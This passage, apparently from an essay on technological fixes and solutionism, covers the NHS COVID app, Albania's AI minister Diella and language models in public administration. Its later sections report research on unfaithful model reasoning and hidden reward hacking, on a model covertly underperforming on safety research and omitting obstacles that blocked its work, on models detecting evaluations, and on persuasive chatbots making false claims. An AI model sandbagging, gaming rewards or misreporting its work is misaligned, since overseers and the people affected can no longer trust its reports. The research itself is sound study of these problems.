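The estimates have wide ranges mainly because nobody knows how people behaved after an alert. The team assumed that the average user reduced risky contacts by 60% until May 2021 and by 40% after that, with 20% and 82% as the outer limits. In *Impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app for England and Wales*, a post about the study, the team says there is no good data on how far the app changed behavior.

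There is better evidence that the alerts reached people more likely to be infected. Users who had recently received one were always at least twice as likely to report a positive test as a randomly chosen person over 16 was to test positive, and 26 times as likely in May 2021, when the virus was rare. But most alerts went to people who never reported an infection. The app sent about 7 million alerts in the year, or 730 for each death prevented. If each alert kept someone at home for ten days, that would be up to 7,300 days at home per death prevented.

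Whether this is worth it is a question of values, like the speed limit in O'Reilly's plan, but here people could decide for themselves. In July 2021 alerts became so common that newspapers wrote of a "pingdemic". The number of phones with tracing switched on fell from 13.9 million in late June to 10.6 million in late September.

The app achieved little where few people used it. At the June 2021 peak, 29% of people over 16 in England and Wales had tracing switched on, so the chance that two strangers on a bus both had it on was only about 8% (0.29 × 0.29). Doubling the number of users would have raised this to 34%. *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app* (Sun, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) estimated that a similar app prevented at most 10,894 infections between March and July 2021 in Canada, which has nearly two-thirds as many people as England and Wales.

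### The case for technical fixes

According to Brookings' *Can We Design A Good Technical Fix?*, Weinberg defended technological fixes because they ease the most urgent pain while people work out fuller solutions. For COVID-19, the fuller solution was vaccination, which began in December 2020. Kendall and colleagues put the share of recorded cases that ended in death at 1.5% in autumn 2020 and 0.2% in the Delta wave of summer 2021. Someone whose infection was delayed from October to the following July was therefore about seven times less likely to die. The app did not address the causes of the pandemic, but delaying infections was still useful.

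Hight and Norbisrath (2021), in *The social nature of technology fixes*, argue that the concept of a technological fix is value-neutral and that many worries about fixes rest on a misunderstanding of it. Sætra and Selinger, in *Technological remedies for social problems*, separate techno-fixes from techno-solutionism. They judge definitions by how well they match ordinary language, how clear and neutral they are, and how consistently people can apply them. Morozov's term "solutionism" is openly pejorative, so it fails the neutrality test. If fixes and solutionism are separate concepts, a critic who agrees that the NHS app was a fix must still show that it was also solutionism.

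People can also choose whether to use a technical fix, and more than 21 million downloaded this app. Downloading it was stronger consent than Rotterdam claimants or A-level pupils gave, though it was not a collective decision. Some later users also had a practical reason to install it, because from spring 2021 many venues had to take visitors' details and scanning a code with the app was the easiest way to give them.

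### Who could afford to stay at home

The app could prompt people to isolate, but it could not replace the income they lost by doing so. Statutory sick pay was £95.85 a week, so someone who earned £400 a week and had no other sick pay lost about £300 for each week at home. Four days after the app's launch, the government introduced a £500 payment in England for people on low incomes who had to isolate. But people alerted by the app could not claim it until December, because the app kept them anonymous to protect their privacy, and they could not prove that they had received an alert.

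The independent UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its report on testing, tracing and isolation in November 2026. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, the report found that a lack of financial and practical support made people less likely to isolate, and that people without good access to digital technology had trouble using the apps. Nottingham Trent University's *Financial support and self-isolation* (2026) reports that Richard Machin, a social policy expert who gave evidence to the Inquiry, also identified financial hardship as a significant barrier. By Briers's figures, about 14 million of the 48 million eligible adults had no phone that could run the app.

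Morozov was right about what was missing, but his argument also requires that the app was the reason it was missing, and the evidence for that is weak. The UK had stopped most community testing in March 2020 for lack of laboratory capacity, before ministers announced any app. Human tracers kept working alongside the app, and the two methods complemented each other. Tracers were better at finding contacts in the same household or school, while the app could find strangers, such as fellow bus passengers. The app also kept up when cases surged, whereas tracers then reached fewer contacts per case. It cost well under 1% of the £37 billion that the government budgeted for testing and tracing over two years, and Dido Harding, who ran the program, called it the cherry on the cake and not the cake. Other countries combined an app with better support. In Germany, for example, the law replaced the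 lost earnings of people whom health offices ordered into quarantine.

Paying people more to isolate would also have made the app more effective. In the model, the number of cases prevented is proportional to how much alerted people reduce their contacts. If higher payments had raised that reduction from 60% to 75%, the same alerts would have prevented a quarter more cases.

### When a fix becomes solutionism

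The case suggests that a technical fix is solutionist when the people who adopt it use it as a reason to stop dealing with something else the problem requires. To apply this criterion, a critic has to find out what the fix depends on but does not provide, and then whether officials supplied less of it, or stopped discussing it, because they had the fix.

Whether a fix is solutionist does not depend on whether it works. Canada's app did little, but that alone doesn't make it solutionist. An app that saved 9,600 lives would be solutionist if ministers had cited it as a reason for refusing higher sick pay. Weinberg's free air conditioners for Watts would be solutionist even if they had prevented riots, because they were meant to let the government avoid dealing with any problem other than the heat.

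A change in the stated problem is another warning sign. The Dutch government first presented its app, CoronaMelder, as relief for overworked contact tracers. Over time the unchanged app acquired quite different aims. When officials look for new problems to justify the same solution, they have probably stopped asking what the original problem needed.

On the available evidence, the NHS app was a legitimate fix, but it was part of a government response that neglected the people asked to stay at home. That judgement would change if a cabinet paper showed that the government had rejected a larger payment for them because the app was working.

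## Albania's AI minister and language models in government offices

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave a cabinet post to a chatbot. Unlike the NHS app, Ofqual's formula and Rotterdam's scores, which could only calculate, a chatbot can read and write ordinary language. Rama named it Diella, after the Albanian word for sun, and put it in charge of public procurement, the state's purchases from private firms. According to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025), he promised that it would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favoritism and that tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption". Fourteen months later, the government was only starting to build the procurement system that Diella is supposed to oversee.

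### A minister that signs nothing

Diella began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the state's online services portal. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which runs the state's digital systems, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, as Pérez reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026). The avatar has the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha. She has sued the government, and Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI* reports that she says she agreed only to appear as the e-Albania assistant. The government denies misusing her likeness.

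The president's decrees made Rama responsible for Diella. Diella therefore had to use his speaking time when it first addressed parliament, according to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*. Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party then asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the passages about Diella. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry and given the prime minister a responsibility found in neither the constitution nor the law.

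The court dismissed the request in October 2026 without deciding whether the passages were constitutional. It considered three ways it might have reviewed them, according to its announcement, printed in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026). The court can review general rules, but these passages affected only the prime minister. It can settle disputes over powers between branches of the state, but the deputies were not a party to any such dispute. It can also check whether an official is eligible for office, but the judges found no official whose eligibility they could check.

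The full reasoning followed in November. In excerpts quoted by Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the judges call Diella an AI program without legal capacity and a tool for processing data in tenders. They add that it has no ministry, since a ministry has staff, property and legal responsibility. The government won, but the court's reasoning undercuts the idea of Diella as a minister, because it holds that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. Two judges dissented and would have struck out the contested passages.

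In a speech published by the Albanian Council of Ministers, Rama likewise promised that the competent commission, meaning the officials who already award contracts, would make the final decision using information from Diella, and that outsiders would be able to audit every step. He also described the move to AI as at an advanced stage. Yet in November 2026, in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he said the government was now ready to start building the new system. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, also from the agency, reports that the economy minister hopes to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of next year, which seems to mean autumn 2027.

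There are therefore no results to judge. Rama points out that the state awarded 2.4% of its contracts without open competition last year, against 31% in 2012, and that 23% of contracts attracted only one bid in 2025, against 32.3% in the European Union. Those are good figures, but the system he was announcing did not produce them. Charter 97 reports that experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations credited Diella in December 2025 with more efficient and impartial procurement decisions, but it is hard to see how Diella could have achieved this if construction had not begun.

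### Who writes the tender

Suppose an official specifies that a hospital's new scanner must have an opening at least 82 centimeters wide. Only one supplier sells such a machine, for €1.2 million. Another offers an 80-centimeter model for €900,000 that would serve patients just as well. An incorruptible scoring system would reject the cheaper bid for not meeting the specification, and the hospital would pay €300,000 too much. Whoever chose the 82-centimeter minimum decided the result before any bid arrived.

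The Albanian plan goes beyond scoring. According to European Movement in Albania's *Working Group for Chapter 5* (2026), the record of a June meeting, AI will also estimate contract values, draft specifications, handle complaints and help manage contracts after the award. Diella will collect bidders' documents from more than 40 public registries, so that officials can no longer tamper with them. That would prevent some familiar frauds, but an official who wanted to favor the expensive scanner could still do it earlier, by telling the system that the hospital treats unusually large patients, or by influencing how the system works.

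Past corruption can also enter the system through its data. If the system estimates a road's value from earlier contracts that were inflated by a fifth, a road that should cost €1 million gets a ceiling of €1.2 million, and every bid below that looks reasonable. At the June meeting Alba Brojka, a digital policy analyst, warned that a system trained on distorted records may keep favoring the same firms. She added that Albania's procurement records are incomplete and partly undigitized, and that its institutions have little capacity to audit algorithms.

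A bid-scoring system could miss much of the corruption alleged at AKSHI, the agency that built Diella. Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). They also suspect that the kidnapping of a technology entrepreneur, who was threatened with death, was meant to make him withdraw his appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. Tirana Times reports that the agency's director and deputy director were placed under house arrest. Nobody had been indicted by August, and the contract for Diella is not among the tenders in question. If the suspicion about the kidnapping is right, software monitoring those tenders would have recorded a drop in appeals and might have scored it as an improvement.

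AKSHI, whose leaders are accused of rigging tenders, also led the working group that wrote the requirements for the new procurement system, which the World Bank approved. The system is meant to prevent tender rigging. Vox News' *Under the scrutiny of SPAK, AKSHI predicts 47.7 million Euros in investments* (February 2026) reported that the agency, already under investigation, planned to tender about €12 million of work on the system that year.

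The strong form of the foreclosure claim fails here, as it did in England. Deputies challenged Diella in the highest court, and newspapers investigated its makers. The evidence better supports the weaker form. The best-known dispute, over whether a program can be a minister, mattered little in practice because the program had no powers. The legal basis for AI in procurement was an amendment that took effect in March 2024, eighteen months before Diella's appointment. Brojka objects that the amendment allows AI in several stages of procurement without specifying the type of technology or who is responsible for what. By the time civil society groups discussed this in June 2026, the requirements for the system had already been approved.

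Diella would be solutionist in the sense suggested by the NHS app if the government had used it as a reason to neglect something else, but there is little sign of that so far. The procurement agency has certified 904 officials through its training programs, and Rama says many failures come from a lack of expertise rather than corruption. His original promise was solutionist because it treated corruption as a weakness of the people who score bids, but the program behind it is more ordinary and more sensible.

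### Language models in the back office

Other governments use language models with less publicity, and Albania has also used them this way. Brojka (2026), in *AI in public Procurement*, mentions that Albania uses AI to translate its legislation and align it with EU law.

British officials use a tool called Consult to sort answers to public consultations. A language model proposes a list of themes, officials correct the list, and the model then assigns each answer to one or more themes. In its first live use, in 2025, Consult sorted more than 2,000 answers to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures such as fillers. The UK government reported that the results nearly matched those of officials who sorted the answers by hand. Later that year Consult sorted more than 50,000 answers for a review of the water industry in about two hours, at a cost of £240. Staff then spent 22 hours checking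 the results, or about 1.6 seconds per answer, which is too little time to have read them all.

Agreement with human sorters is a reasonable test of sorting, but it does not assess the questions, which the department writes. If someone answers a question about licensing fillers by saying the real problem is what advertising does to teenage girls, a good model can give that answer its own theme, which a tick-box form could not. But a minister in a hurry will read only the top of the results table, and this theme will be a single line lower down, perhaps with a count of 14.

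Evaluations of general office use are less favourable. In a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant among 20,000 British civil servants, users estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial separately and found no evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. Both findings can be true, since people are poor judges of how long their work takes and may use the time they save on emails to write more of them.

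The American cases show what happens when someone frames the task carelessly. In 2025 ProPublica obtained the code of a tool that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had used on contracts of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The tool instructed a language model to label contracts "munchable" if the VA could do without them. The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and it valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth about $35,000. It labeled over 2,000 contracts munchable. A human still had to cancel them, and the VA said its staff reviewed the list.

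These errors came from a rushed program and an old model, and a current model given the whole contract would probably make few of them. But an engineer with no background in health care had written the instruction, a few lines on what veterans' hospitals could do without, and a better model would only have applied that view more accurately.

ProPublica also reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's top lawyer reportedly told staff that they did not need perfect rules, only ones that were "good enough". Officials usually discover a rule's flaws while drafting it, for instance that a limit on drivers' hours makes no sense for snowplows. A model could also help find such flaws, but only if officials want to look for them, and a department that mainly wants speed may not.

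### Officials who decide on paper

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, argued in 2026 that AI does not promise a post-human bureaucracy. This fits their 2025 Science article with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, which compares large models with print, markets and bureaucracies. All of these let people use information that others have gathered. A price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and loses most of the detail. An official category such as "unemployed" does the same, and a language model condenses a huge body of writing. On this view, an office that adopts a model adds another way of summarizing to those it already has, and people will go on fighting over what the summaries leave out.

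Albania supports the argument that AI in government still depends on people and institutions. Its AI minister relies on an agency, a World Bank loan, 40 registries that somebody has to keep accurate, and a commission that signs the decisions. The argument is weaker for systems that can work alone for long periods. A summary has no effect until someone reads it, whereas an AI agent can write to a bidder, compare the reply with the registries and draft the award. People would still set the agent's goals, but only a few might be involved, and they might not follow what it does.

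*The Chancellor Trap*, a 2026 paper, discusses the risk that officials will formally make decisions but depend on an AI system for the information they need to make them. Chancellors once prepared the papers that monarchs signed. Monarchs could refuse, but most of what they knew about the matter came from the chancellor.

Albania's commissions could end up in this position. If 30 firms submit 400 pages each, one person reading a page every two minutes needs 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Diella's report might take an hour to read. A member who suspects a mistake must either sign or spend weeks on the files, and the report will nearly always be right. Rama's promise that anyone can check each step by hand is of some use to a losing bidder with lawyers, but it doesn't help much if nobody on the commission has the time. After some years the members may also lose the skill, since they learned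 it by reading files.

A government could test whether its officials check a language model's reports by planting errors in some of them, such as a qualified bidder marked as disqualified, and counting how many the commission catches. If members catch one in twenty, they are making the final decision in name only. Ministers have long signed papers they hadn't read, so running the same test on reports by junior staff would show whether the problem is new.

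If the system makes many of the decisions, its own honesty matters more. A second 2026 paper, *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, tested the honesty of language-model agents in simulations where they held government posts and governed together under several different structures of authority. A separate judge applied a fixed rubric to 28,112 transcript segments, looking for rule-breaking and abuse of office. Governance structure affected corruption more than the choice of model did.

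For example, suppose one model breaks the rules in 10% of episodes when another office must approve its spending and in 50% when no one checks, while a second model does so in 15% and 55%. Changing the model moves the rate by 5 points, and changing the structure moves it by 40. The finding holds only for models that were not already near the top of the scale, because a better structure makes little visible difference when a model breaks the rules almost everywhere. Light safeguards helped in some settings but did not reliably prevent severe failures.

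The number of segments makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because segments from one simulation resemble one another and the judge may repeat the same errors. If the researchers had compared more extreme models or milder differences in structure, the choice of model might have mattered more than structure. Still, the result goes against the idea that software is incorruptible by nature because it has no relatives to favor and no personal wealth to increase. It suggests that Albania should worry less about which company's model Diella runs on than about whether an independent office can overrule Diella and read its logs.

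### Morozov's change of mind

Since attacking O'Reilly, Morozov has extended his complaint from apps to the idea of intelligence behind AI. In *The AI We Deserve*, a 2024 essay in Boston Review, he argues that military and corporate backers wanted machines that reach a given goal efficiently, and that this shaped what the field built. He contrasts this goal-driven approach with an idea from the engineer and novelist Hans Otto Storm, who wrote about eoliths, stones that early people supposedly picked up because the shape suggested a use. An axe-maker starts with a plan, but someone who picks up an eolith finds out what it is for by handling it, and Morozov would like more technology to work that way.

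In 2013 the remedy for solutionism seemed to be to debate a problem before solving it. In *Socialism After AI* Morozov argues that this is not enough. People form their values partly by using AI, so criteria fixed beforehand, even democratically, will miss what they come to care about. He is criticizing the economic historian Aaron Benanav, whose two-part essay *Beyond Capitalism* (New Left Review, 2025) proposed an economy that judges investments by several criteria at once, such as ecological cost and the quality of work, instead of by profit alone, with citizens setting the priorities democratically.

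Suppose a town votes that its planning office must be fast, cheap and fair, and then installs an AI administrator. Residents start asking it at midnight why the neighbors may build an extension, and they dispute its answers. After two years, they most value being able to argue with the office and get a reply, which the town had not included in its criteria. A review against those criteria would record faster permits but miss this benefit.

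Over the same two years, residents might instead stop attending planning meetings, lose touch with one another, and not miss either. Their values would still have formed through use. In 2013, Morozov would have called this invisible barbed wire and would not have accepted the residents' contentment as a defense. His later position needs a way to tell a good change in people's values from a bad one, and the claim that values form through use doesn't provide one.

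Much of Benanav's answer was already in *Beyond Capitalism*. People are to revise his criteria as they see the results, and part of the economy, which he calls the free sector, exists so that associations can try out ways of living and working that nobody has planned. New values can come from there, and the rest of society can then argue about whether to adopt them. So he can accept that use changes people and still hold that they need a common procedure for deciding what to do about it. Without one, the values that spread will be those of whoever designs the most widely used system.

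Benanav's argument is stronger for procurement. Bidders need to know the criteria before they bid, and an official who could decide the purpose of a tender while reading the offers could choose one that favours a friend. Morozov's point applies to the longer-term question of what the whole system is for. O'Reilly's periodic review measured results against the original goal, and Morozov gives a reason to also ask users at each review what they now want that the goal leaves out.

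### An administrator that questions the task

Foreclosure works because most technical systems can only produce answers to a fixed question. Rotterdam's decision trees could not show that the city was looking for the wrong thing, and the income meter could not show that rich Italians kept their money abroad. A capable language model could point out such problems. Given the scanner tender, it could write that only one machine on the market meets the 82-centimeter requirement, that the hospital's patient records show no need for the requirement, and that dropping it would admit a bid €300,000 lower. Given a year of contracts, it might add that most of the waste comes from work that no inspector checks after the award, so better scoring will not save much. Given Rotterdam's project, it could have flagged that the city counted mistakes on a form together with hidden salaries.

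This is the strongest argument for AI administrators, and it starts from the critics' own complaint. A human official can notice the same things, but usually sees one file at a time and has a career to protect. If the prosecutors are right, a person in Albania who objects to a tender may risk more than their career. A model can examine every tender, compare it with all the others, and raise the objection each time, even if earlier objections were ignored.

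The model would also make mistakes. If 50 of 1,000 tenders had a rigged specification, and the model spotted 80% of these but wrongly objected to 10% of the honest ones, it would raise 40 justified objections and 95 unjustified ones. Only about 30% of its warnings would be right. That resembles the hit rate of Rotterdam's list, but people can answer a warning in words, whereas a welfare claimant could not reply to a score of 0.83. The hospital, for example, can reply that it treats many patients with severe obesity, and a doctor can confirm it.

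A more serious difficulty is that the people using the model decide whether it may object and who reads its objections. The team that wrote the "munchable" instruction had not asked the model what was wrong with it. A ministry can tell a system to score the bids and add nothing, and a well-behaved system will usually comply. The ministry can also let the system object and send the objections to the official who wrote the specification. Even a plausible objection does not show what actually drove the system's recommendation, which has to be tested through experiments on the reasons that AI systems give.

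Some disputes cannot be settled by drawing attention to them. The model can show that the money for a new motorway would pay for rural clinics, but it cannot decide between them for Albanians, and a government that let it do so would close off the debate in a new way. It can alert people to a choice they would not otherwise have known about, but only if its objections are made public. Albania could require each tender to be published with Diella's objections and the ministry's written answer before any firm submits a bid.

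## Experiments on the reasons that AI systems give

Rouvroy and Berns assumed that the systems they described did not deal with meaning at any stage, from collecting data to acting on it. They cited the semiotician Umberto Eco's remark that one can calculate with signals regardless of what they mean, and quoted the sociologist Maurizio Lazzarato on machinery that "does not speak, but functions". Lazzarato's phrase describes Rotterdam's score well, but not an AI administrator.

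### A reply or a symptom

On one reading, the premise is out of date, and much of the bypass claim no longer holds. Rouvroy and Berns left room for this reading when they noted that social networks did not fit their picture. Many users there work obsessively at presenting a self, and Rouvroy and Berns suggested that this was because the networks are full of language that means something to people. The abstract of *Algorithmic realism vs the matters of law* similarly contrasts digital data, which it calls "pre-semiotic", with law, which consists of texts that people interpret. A language model works on such texts. Rouvroy (2014), in *Algorithmic Governmentality and the End(s) of Critique*, wrote that algorithmic personalization rests on "avoidance of any confrontation with individuals". If so, a program that asks the woman with the sick mother about her water bill and reads her answer works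 differently.

On the other reading, language has become one more signal. The woman's letter enters a model as numbers, much as her water bill does. In *Le gouvernement algorithmique ou l'art de ne pas changer le monde*, an interview that predates ChatGPT, Rouvroy (2016) uses an example from Foucault's history of medicine that illustrates what could then go wrong. Eighteenth-century doctors began by asking patients what was the matter, while their successors asked where it hurt. Doctors stopped treating the patient's own account as knowledge and treated it, at best, as another symptom.

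An AI administrator could take "I was nursing my mother" in the woman's letter as a reason under the rule on absences and ask for confirmation from the hospital. Or its training could have linked long, apologetic letters with people who later had to repay money, so that writing one counted against her. Researchers can tell the two apart by keeping the letter's length and tone but replacing her reason with one the rules don't accept, such as a holiday. If the decision stays the same, the model was not responding to her reason.

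Several philosophers lean toward the second reading. Lagdameo (2025), in *Digital Governmentality*, argues that systems like ChatGPT quietly shape what people do and what counts as true. *Do Humans and Machines Dream of Resistance?* proposes the term "datapolitics" for a power that treats both people and generative AI as programmable information in order to anticipate what they may do. Neither argument depends on how a model handles a particular sentence, so either result of the letter experiment would be compatible with both.

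Ceresa and Ceresa (2026), in *The Democratic Ontology Deficit*, argue that a model trained to predict text learns the form of official language but not the office that gives it force. "I sentence you to ten years" has force only when a judge says it in court, yet a model learns from a ruling and from a forum post about sentencing in the same way. To test this, they recorded a model's internal activity on contrasting texts, found the direction in that activity associated with each concept, and measured how far the activity leaned in that direction on everyday dilemmas. Honesty scored 0.707, while acting in a public role scored −0.047. In a newer model, honesty rose to 0.905 but the civic concepts did not improve. However, all three models were small and are now old, and the dilemmas did not give the model a role, as a benefits office would.

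### Who answers for the sentence

In *Artificial Communication* (2022), the sociologist Elena Esposito sets aside whether machines understand. She builds on Niklas Luhmann's view that communication is complete when the receiver takes an utterance as conveying information, whatever went on in the sender's mind. People can therefore communicate with a program that understands nothing, as long as its answers give them information they can use. On this account, the woman and the AI administrator do communicate.

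Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, accepts Esposito's account of how a machine's sentence can enter a conversation, but points out that it does not explain why anyone should treat the sentence as justified or who has to answer for it. Fenoglio draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means taking on a commitment that others can challenge. In an exchange with a language model, only the people take on such commitments. Fenoglio argues that greater capability would not change this, because having commitments is a position within a social practice and no test of behavior can detect it. The paper leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

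This claim matches how the law has dealt with chatbots so far, though a claim that can't be tested would normally be suspect. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a man whose grandmother had died that he could apply for a bereavement discount after traveling. The airline refused to pay, and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$650 in damages.

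Rouvroy's standard for a just decision is close to Fenoglio's. In the 2016 interview she says a decision is just because the person who makes it can give the reasons for it and stand by them in the particular case. She says an official who follows an automated recommendation only obeys a calculation. An office that uses an AI administrator could meet this standard if its officials adopted the reasons in the draft as their own. To do that honestly, they would need to know whether those reasons had produced the decision.

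### Hints that go unmentioned

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that text always reflected how the model reached its answer, an official could read it and see why the model refused a claim. Researchers have tested whether it does by changing something in the input that should not matter, checking whether the answer changes, and then checking whether the stated reasoning mentions the change.

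In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models stories about two people of different races or other social groups, with a weak hint of wrongdoing attached to each. When the researchers swapped the hints, a model sometimes accused the same person as before and cited the hint now attached to that person. The researchers also biased models in other ways, such as by giving them examples in which the right answer was always option A. Of the 426 explanations they read that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the source of the bias.

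In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models built to reason at length give faithful accounts of their answers. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint pointing to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks that answer is correct. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the change, and a faithful account would mention it. Some of the six kinds of hint were innocent, while others amounted to cheating, such as a grading script that contained the answer.

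When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. One hint presented the answer as obtained through unauthorized access to a system, and Claude disclosed using it in 41% of cases and R1 in 19%. Claude's unfaithful accounts were on average longer than its faithful ones. Training the model to get more answers right raised disclosure at first, but disclosure leveled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one.

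The team also trained models on tasks with a deliberate loophole that earned full marks for a wrong answer. The models learned to use the loophole in more than 99% of cases. In five of the six tasks, they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

An explanation can be unfaithful without hiding anything shameful. In another study from 2025, Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done this, the model described the standard method of carrying the one. It had learned to add and to explain addition separately, and its training had not forced the two to match.

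The hint experiments probably exaggerate the problem for difficult questions. Using a hint like the professor's takes a single step, which a model can do without writing anything down. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in 2025 that when a hint took complicated working to use, models nearly always wrote the working down. An AI administrator's account of a complicated overpayment spread over three years may therefore be fairly reliable. But critics of welfare offices worry about simpler influences, such as a foreign surname or a caseworker's remark that the claimant seemed evasive. These can change a decision in one step, and they are the influences a model is most likely to leave out.

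### A model that kept its objection to itself

A model can also fail to give a reason that it has. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks that differed only in whether they were presented as safety research or capabilities research. The model completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety label and about 16% under the capabilities label, a difference of more than a third. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

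The drop coincided with the model's ethical doubts. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI says that openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. But the model mostly did not refuse openly, and OpenAI's systems for catching such behavior mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for its results. OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

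An AI administrator told to cut benefits for people who miss appointments might have similar doubts. It could check those files carelessly, lose some and report that it had finished. Some claimants would be glad, but the council would not know that its system thought the policy was wrong, so it could not argue with the system or reconsider the policy. Civil servants have always been able to delay policies they dislike, though seldom across a whole city at once. OpenAI found the problem only because it could compare two versions of the same work, and a welfare office has only one.

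OpenAI's next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI reports that extra instructions in its coding agent substantially reduced these omissions. In a benefits office, the missing file might be the hospital's letter, and a refusal that did not mention that the letter was missing would mislead its readers.

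Better tests may not settle the matter, because models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A government that tested an AI administrator only on obviously invented claimants might not learn how it would treat real ones.

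### How chatbots change people's minds

Rouvroy seems to have said little in public about chatbots. The University of Namur lists her, with Degrave and Poullet, under a press item of April 2023 headed "We are not ready for manipulative AI". That was the title of an open letter Belgian academics had written after a man in Belgium killed himself following weeks of conversation with a chatbot. The danger described in the letter is that AI systems address people too well, whereas Rouvroy's objection in 2013 was that systems did not address people at all.

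Morozov feared personal nudges that need no argument, such as a phone that buzzes when its owner takes a second dessert. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of AI persuasion so far, suggests that chatbots persuade people differently. Almost 77,000 British adults each discussed political issues with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a statement on a scale of 0 to 100. The study covered 707 issues and nearly 467,000 checkable claims that the models made.

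Personalizing a model, by giving it details about the person or training it on them, added less than one point to its persuasive effect on average. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%, and changing its prompt raised it by as much as 27%. The most effective prompt told the model to fill its replies with facts and evidence. A small open model trained to persuade could match or beat a much larger commercial one, so the ability is not confined to a few rich companies.

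These gains came with lower accuracy. When GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive setup, the models moved people's opinions by about 16 points and made about 22 checkable claims per conversation of about ten minutes, and around 30% of those claims were inaccurate.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), an earlier and much smaller experiment, suggests that personalization does make AI more persuasive. In the experiment, 900 people debated either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given facts such as its opponent's age and politics, it was more persuasive than a human in 64% of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. Without those facts, its advantage over humans was not statistically reliable. The larger study deserves more weight, but it measured opinions just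 after a conversation, whereas Morozov worried about what people eat, buy and give up. A system that has data on when someone is tired could still influence her by timing its messages, which neither study tested.

The results weaken the idea of a nudge that no one can resist, since even the most persuasive setup left most people some distance from the position the model argued for. They also change the complaint from bypassing people's reasoning to giving them false reasons. The bypass claim says such systems never ask people to weigh reasons, but the participants did, and many of those reasons were false. One definition that El-Sayed and Brown (2024) collect treats manipulation as a matter of incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and a chatbot that openly presents many factual claims is hardly covert. Another defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something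 other than the truth, which is close to what the persuasion-trained models did.

A benefits office would have a motive to use this. Its assistant might tell the woman, politely and with figures, that appeals like hers seldom succeed, that they take eight months, and that she might have to repay more if she lost. If two of these three statements were wrong, she could not easily find out and might drop a good case. The office would have cheated her even though it addressed her as someone who weighs reasons.

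### Officials and their reasons

The reasons people give are not always faithful either. In an experiment published in 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked them to pick the more attractive face. They then used sleight of hand to give people the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time they explained a choice they had not made, and sometimes praised a feature that only the face they had rejected had.

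*Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) found a similar effect in legal professionals. German lawyers threw loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter in an invented case. Those who rolled high chose about eight months on average, and those who rolled low chose about five. The experiment was small, but its design is nearly the same as Anthropic's. The dice act as the hint, and no judgment would list them among its grounds.

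This means that an AI administrator should not have to give perfectly faithful reasons when officials do not. Its unfaithfulness is also easier to measure, because researchers can have a model read a file again ten thousand times with one line changed and no memory of the earlier readings. They mostly can't measure an official's unfaithfulness, because they can't make the official forget the file.

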